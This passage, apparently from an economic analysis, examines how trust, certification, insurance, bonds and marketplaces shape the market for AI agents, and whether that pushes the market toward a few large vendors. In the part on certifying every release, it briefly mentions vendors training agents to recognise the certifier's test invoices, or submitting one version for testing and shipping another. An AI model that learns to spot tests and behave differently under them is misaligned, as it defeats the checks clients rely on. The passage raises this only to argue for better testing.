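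Lovable must pass a new test every quarter to keep its certificate, according to *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* (Gustafsson, 2026). Quarterly testing is much better than yearly testing, but an agent that changes weekly could go through a dozen untested versions between tests. The certification process takes four to eight weeks, so some evidence may be out of date before the vendor receives its certificate.

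AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board recommends a new assessment after any material change, including changes to the base model, instructions, tools, permissions and approval limits. Many weekly releases would therefore require one. To keep this manageable, AIUC suggests testing only the affected parts when the vendor can show that the rest is unchanged. That may be difficult to show for a language model, because training on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones, as in the insecure-code experiment in the first chapter.

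Test results can also become outdated even if the agent stays the same. AIUC's list includes new threats, and a fraudster may invent a trick that the original test did not cover. The standard changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, another audit firm, so a certificate should name the versions of both the standard and the agent.

The certifier could instead test every release automatically. For a vendor that releases weekly, this would cost $26,000 a year at $500 a test, far more than the newcomer earns, but about $1,000 a year at $20 a test. The certifier would have to keep its forged invoices secret and replace them regularly, or vendors could train their agents to recognise them. A dishonest vendor could also submit one version for testing and give clients another. Unannounced tests on the live service, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, would make this riskier for the vendor.

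## Whether the need for trust concentrates the market for agents

A client that worries about misdirected payments may simply buy its invoice agent from a company it has heard of. If most clients did the same, small vendors would struggle however good their agents were. The argument that trust concentrates the market runs as follows:

1. Buyers will not delegate valuable tasks to an agent unless they trust its vendor.
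2. A large firm can supply trust more cheaply, because it has more future profit to lose and more money to pay claims.
3. A small vendor can buy substitutes such as bonds, insurance and certificates, but much of their cost is fixed and takes a larger share of a small vendor's sales.
4. Buyers therefore choose large firms, and a few of them end up with most of the market.

Each of the first three steps is partly true. The fourth also assumes that a vendor's advantage keeps growing long after the vendor has stopped being small.

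### Who sells agents in late 2026

A few companies already receive most of what businesses spend on deploying AI. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's annual report on how businesses use AI, estimates this spending at $177 billion a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of it, up from 50% a year earlier. The total includes direct payments for access to base models, so it does not measure spending on agents alone.

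The figures for coding are more relevant. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take $24 billion, or 70%, of the $34 billion that businesses spend on AI coding tools, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). A year earlier they had about $1 billion, less than a quarter of a much smaller market. Independent coding companies such as Cursor and Cognition lost share even though their sales almost tripled, to $10.1 billion.

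Other kinds of work have different leaders. The table combines Menlo Ventures' estimates with the leading firms named in SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

| Kind of work | Annual AI spending | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | Anthropic and OpenAI (70%) |
| Customer success | $2.7 billion | The start-ups Sierra and Decagon |
| IT | $1.6 billion | Established software firms (91%), led by ServiceNow |
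| Human resources | $0.9 billion | Established software firms (68%), led by Workday |

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. Its estimates are based partly on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at large American companies, so they are weak evidence of what small businesses such as plumbers or dentists buy.

The ranking also changes with the measure. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 162 organisations named their main platform for running agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. But Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic has the largest share of business spending on direct access to models, at 55%. Microsoft and Anthropic had each come first in earlier rounds of Marshall's survey, though the sample changed every time.

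Revenue shares can make start-ups look stronger than they are, because some companies in this category are enormous. In 2025, Menlo Ventures credited start-ups with 63% of revenue from AI applications, up from 36% a year before. But Anthropic and OpenAI have about 89% of the revenue among the 34 AI start-ups that The Information tracks, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*.

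### Where buyers need trust least

Buyers need less trust when they can check the work. A coding agent can run tests on its own code, and so can the customer. Menlo Ventures cites this as one reason businesses spend so much on coding agents. They spend less than a thirtieth as much on AI for human resources, where more depends on judgment. Buyers seem to delegate most where mistakes are easiest to catch, which supports the first step of the argument.

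Coding buyers, however, surely need less trust than a client that lets an agent send money unsupervised, though they do need some, because an agent can delete files or leak passwords. If the need for trust were the main cause of concentration, coding should be one of the last markets to concentrate. Instead, two companies' combined share of the coding market rose from under a quarter to 70% in a year.

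A lack of trust can also shrink a market without concentrating it, because large vendors lose business as well as small ones. A client that trusts no agent with its bank account, for example, may keep its bookkeeper, or let an agent prepare payments for a person to approve.

### Ratings and the value of a famous name

A famous name is most useful to buyers who know little about the individual seller. Online reviews gave restaurant and hotel customers much more information, and two studies measured the effect on chains.

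*Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (Luca, 2011) matched restaurants' ratings on the review site Yelp with their revenue. The data covered all restaurants in Seattle from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). Good restaurants tend to have both high ratings and high revenue, so a simple comparison could not show whether the ratings brought in customers. But Yelp rounded the average it displayed to the nearest half star. It showed three stars for a restaurant averaging 3.24 and three and a half for one averaging 3.26, although diners had rated them almost equally.

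Luca compared restaurants just above and below such thresholds and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. The whole effect came from independent restaurants rather than chains. Chains also lost market share as Yelp spread, but the rounding method does not apply to this finding, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

*Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain Affiliation* (Hollenbeck, 2018) followed 5,265 Texas hotels from 2000 to 2015, using tax records and 1.44 million online reviews. Because chain hotels may have better locations than independent ones, Hollenbeck measured how revenue changed in the same building at 663 hotels that joined or left a chain during those years. The table shows how much more a chain hotel earned than an equivalent independent one.

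| Location | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All hotels | 31.8% | 19.3% |
| Small or rural markets | 25% | 6.9% |
| Medium-sized towns and suburbs | 33.4% | 13.7% |
| Large cities | 34.5% | 25.9% |

The overall premium fell by about two-fifths. The drop was roughly 12 percentage points for one- and two-star hotels but much smaller for better ones, where loyalty schemes may matter more than reassurance about quality. More, longer and more recent reviews were each associated with higher revenue for independent hotels but not for chains. TripAdvisor's decisions in 2009 and 2012 to require longer reviews changed the amount of information for reasons unrelated to demand for rooms, and a test based on those changes gave similar results.

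Both studies suggest that large firms have an advantage partly because customers already know them, and that better information can reduce that part of the advantage. Reviews would do less for a vendor whose agent handles invoices, because the agent's errors are rare, and published test results would have to inform clients as reviews informed hotel guests. Reviews could help a small vendor more if its agent answers customers' questions or drafts letters, because clients see those mistakes quickly.

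### What trust costs at two sizes

The third step of the argument depends on how much of the cost is fixed. For example, a small vendor might have $200,000 in annual sales from about 17 clients, while a large one has $200 million from ten agents. Each agent needs $30,000 of testing against forged documents or similar threats, and a $20,000 audit. Insurance costs 2% of sales, with a minimum premium of $7,000. Each vendor also buys a bond equal to its annual sales. The small vendor pays 3% of the bond's value and the large one 1.5%, which are the two ends of the usual range for construction firms.

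| Annual cost | $200,000 in sales | $200 million in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $30,000 (15%) | $300,000 (0.15%) |
| Audits | $20,000 (10%) | $200,000 (0.1%) |
| Insurance | $7,000 (3.5%) | $4 million (2%) |
| Surety bond | $6,000 (3%) | $3 million (1.5%) |
| Total | $63,000 (31.5%) | $7.5 million (3.75%) |

Only the bond rates come from a real market, and sureties may charge more for software. The other prices are assumptions, and few clients would ask for all four protections. But the pattern does not depend much on the exact prices, because tests and audits account for almost nine-tenths of the gap between the two vendors. Insurance and bonds add little to the gap because they cost more as a vendor grows.

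If half of the small vendor's revenue is profit before these costs, it keeps $37,000 of its $100,000 after paying them. Full collateral, if a surety demanded it, would cost the vendor another $20,000 a year, assuming that tying up money costs it 10% a year. The large vendor could probably get its bond on the basis of its accounts.

Sharing the fixed costs would reduce the small vendor's disadvantage. If it paid $1,000 a year for automated tests from a common pool and $5,000 for a simpler audit, its total cost would fall to $19,000, or 9.5% of sales. It would still spend a larger share of its sales than its large rival, but a better agent or more attentive service could outweigh the difference.

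Even at the full price, fixed costs of this size cannot explain a market with two or three sellers. A vendor with one agent and $5 million in sales would spend 1% of its revenue on tests and an audit. If a million firms each paid $12,000 a year for an invoice agent, the market would have room for 2,400 vendors of that size. A vendor that grew from $5 million to $500 million in sales would save less than one percentage point of revenue. The costs in the table threaten vendors with a handful of clients, but they matter little to competition between medium-sized and very large vendors.

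The cost of earning trust would favour large vendors only if it rose with the size of the market. That could happen if vendors competed by building famous brands or ever larger security teams, because a rival would then have to match the leader's spending to win the same clients.

### When buyers fear liability

A small vendor can lose customers even if a new rule costs it nothing, because the buyer must answer to the regulator and may drop the vendor as a result. This happened quickly under the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

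Websites use outside technology vendors to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors. From 25 May 2018, a website that let these vendors misuse personal data risked a fine of up to 4% of its global revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, a total that rises when large vendors gain share from small ones.

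| Change from before the law | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | None |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | None |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

In a market of four equal vendors, a 17% increase in the index would mean that one had grown from 25% to about 43%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. The increase was no larger on websites that asked visitors for consent, so the websites themselves seem to have chosen the larger vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer large vendors because they offer better products or a lower legal risk, but the data cannot separate the two motives.

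The reversal by December is harder to interpret. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed when no penalties came. Use of these vendors had also been growing for years, and there was no good comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. The effect lasted longest in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

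Firms that buy AI agents may behave the same way. A company that could be liable for its hiring agent's discrimination, as in the Workday case, has a reason to choose a vendor that its lawyers already know. This pressure on small vendors comes from customers, whereas the Texas bond requirement drove out small oil producers by raising their costs. A small vendor could reduce that pressure with a certificate or an insurance policy, but only if the buyer's lawyers accept the document as readily as they would accept a well-known vendor.

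### Marketplaces that vouch for small vendors

A marketplace can spread the cost of tests, identity checks and insurance over hundreds of vendors, which would remove much of the small vendors' disadvantage shown in the cost table. The vendors would then depend on the marketplace, which may use its position to charge them more, favour some over others or compete with them.

#### Fees

Hotel chains show how much the owner of a trusted brand can charge. Most chain hotels in Hollenbeck's data belonged to independent owners who paid to use the brand. Royalties were typically 7% to 10% of revenue, roughly half of what the brand added to revenue in 2015. An agent marketplace might likewise keep about half of the benefit it creates.

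A fee also reduces the future profit that keeps a vendor honest. If the newcomer with one client paid 10% of its $1,000 monthly revenue, its monthly profit would fall from $500 to $400 and its reputational capital from $25,000 to $20,000. It would then need a deposit of $40,000 instead of $35,000 to make its promise to run its tests credible. A marketplace that takes a large share must therefore monitor vendors more closely itself.

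#### Ranking and competition

If a marketplace's badge steers buyers as strongly as the one in the freelancing experiment, the marketplace can shift clients from one vendor to another by reassigning the badge. It could award the badge for passing tests or for paying the highest fee.

The owner of a marketplace may also sell agents. It can see which products succeed and at what price, then launch its own and list it at the top of the page. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that competition will depend partly on whether platforms work with rivals' agents or exclude them. Security gives platforms a credible reason to exclude rivals. JPMorgan's refusal to let outside agents use customers' logins protects accounts, but a bank with its own invoice agent could use a similar rule to keep out competitors.

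Business customers already worry about this kind of dependence. In Marshall's survey, a third of firms expected their main controls over agents by the end of 2026 to be a mixture of a model developer's service and outside software, and 26% expected to use the developer's service alone. When asked for their main concern about leaving control to a developer, 28% named inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% named lock-in.

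#### Taking a record elsewhere

A vendor with 1,000 good ratings on one marketplace may have none on another. Suppose the established invoice vendor would lose six months of income, about $56,000 in present value, if it moved and had to start again. The marketplace could raise its fee by about $1,100 a month, or 5.6% of the vendor's revenue, before the vendor would gain by leaving. If the vendor could take its record with it and lost only one month's income, that limit would fall to about 1% of revenue.

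Ratings on a public ledger are portable. Under the ERC-8004 standard, any marketplace can read an agent's ratings without permission. But most reviewers on the three blockchains studied earlier looked like Sybil identities, so a new marketplace would have little reason to believe them. A more useful record would carry the signature of the vendor's previous marketplace and state how many paid jobs the vendor had completed, how many disputes it had lost, and when it had changed its base model.

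A marketplace has little incentive to supply that record unless a contract or law requires it. The GDPR gives individuals a right to transfer their personal data, but that right does not cover incorporated vendors. Vendors can protect themselves to some extent by asking clients for signed reports that do not belong to any marketplace. They can also take an independent certificate with them when they leave. A certificate that relies on a platform's built-in safeguards, such as the one ElevenLabs offers its customers, is less portable because a departing vendor would have to replace those safeguards.

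### Other causes of concentration

Large developers would have advantages even if every buyer trusted every vendor equally. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point to the computing power, data and skilled staff that a base model requires, and to economies of scale and scope. Training a model is expensive but each additional use costs little, so the developer with the most customers can spread the training cost most widely.

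An invoice vendor that rents a model avoids the cost of training one, but the model's developer may also become its competitor. If the vendor spends $500 a month per client, including $200 for a model that the developer runs for $80, the developer can sell its own invoice agent for $120 less than the vendor and earn the same profit per client. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish developers that sell agents on their own models from firms such as Sierra and Decagon, which adapt other companies' models. They expect that if agent vendors need to own a base model to succeed, the market for agents will become about as concentrated as the market for models.

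Whether the market for models will stay concentrated is in dispute. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce, with prices that barely covered running costs. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that this competition will continue because followers can match the best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost. They also think user data has become less important, since developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. That would weaken the cycle in which more users lead to a better model, which attracts still more users.

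Spending in 2026 only partly fits Goldstein and Salib's argument, because cheaper alternatives exist but most of the money still goes to the leaders. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that open-source models cost American businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for), against about $0.70 for closed models. Open-source models' share of use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Goldstein and Salib also leave out the effects of one firm owning several layers of the industry, which become a problem for the invoice vendor when its supplier starts to compete with it.

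Whether a small vendor has to pay a competitor for access to a model depends on the task. Customers will pay for the newest model to write difficult software, because a better model does more of the work. Matching invoices to orders probably does not need the newest model, and a vendor that can use a six-month-old open-source model does not have to buy access from a competitor.

Distribution is another advantage for established firms. A company that keeps its staff records with Workday can add a Workday agent without moving any data or approving a new supplier. This helps explain why established firms lead in IT and human resources. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026) credits these firms with both wide distribution and customer trust, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

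Comparing markets can roughly separate the causes of concentration. Ownership of the best models should matter most in coding, where developers have gained the most. Distribution should matter most where an established firm already holds the customer's records, and established firms do lead there. Trust should matter most where errors are expensive and hard to see, as with agents that make payments, but market shares for those agents are not available. The existing figures are therefore weak evidence for or against trust as a cause. An experiment that gave randomly chosen small vendors a credible guarantee and measured how many clients they won would provide much better evidence.

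### Whether concentration would be efficient

Some small vendors may survive only because other people pay for their mistakes. Suppose a careless, judgment-proof newcomer skips its tests and charges $900 a month instead of $1,000. Its client saves $1,200 a year but faces an extra 5% annual risk of a $40,000 loss that the vendor will not cover, an expected cost of $2,000 a year. A client that understood the risk would go elsewhere and be $800 a year better off on average.

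Testing gives vendors a reason to reach a certain size. The tests cost $30,000 and the expected loss is $2,000 per client, so they are worth running for 15 clients or more. If 15 newcomers merged or shared their tests, all their clients could have tested agents at a reasonable cost. The Texas bond requirement seems to have had a similar effect by moving production to larger firms.

This reasoning supports vendors with 15 clients each, but not a market with only three sellers. As vendors grow beyond that size, the gains from sharing the tests shrink and may be smaller than the cost of weaker competition. If the remaining vendors could raise their price from $1,000 to $1,200 a month, each client would pay $2,400 more a year, which is more than the $2,000 of expected harm that the tests prevent. Much of the increase would be a transfer from clients to vendors, but clients that went back to paying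 bills by hand would lose the benefit of the agent.

Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power can be useful because the prospect of high profits encourages innovation. This argument is more persuasive for base models, which are expensive to develop, than for an invoice agent that a few people can build in months. Klein and Leffler showed that reputation depends on some profit above cost, but the established invoice vendor earns enough with only twenty clients.

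Large vendors don't always bear the full cost of the harm they cause either, even though they can pay a court award. Outsiders may not know or be able to prove whose agent harmed them, and customers may not punish a firm for harming someone else. Requiring collateral can also remove the wrong small vendors, because founders who have a house to pledge aren't necessarily the careful ones.

Concentration also makes the worst failures larger. If 1,000 clients are spread evenly over 50 vendors, a faulty release that costs each client $40,000 does $800,000 of damage. If they all use one vendor, the same fault costs $40 million. If the 50 vendors shared a base model, this difference would be smaller but would not disappear.
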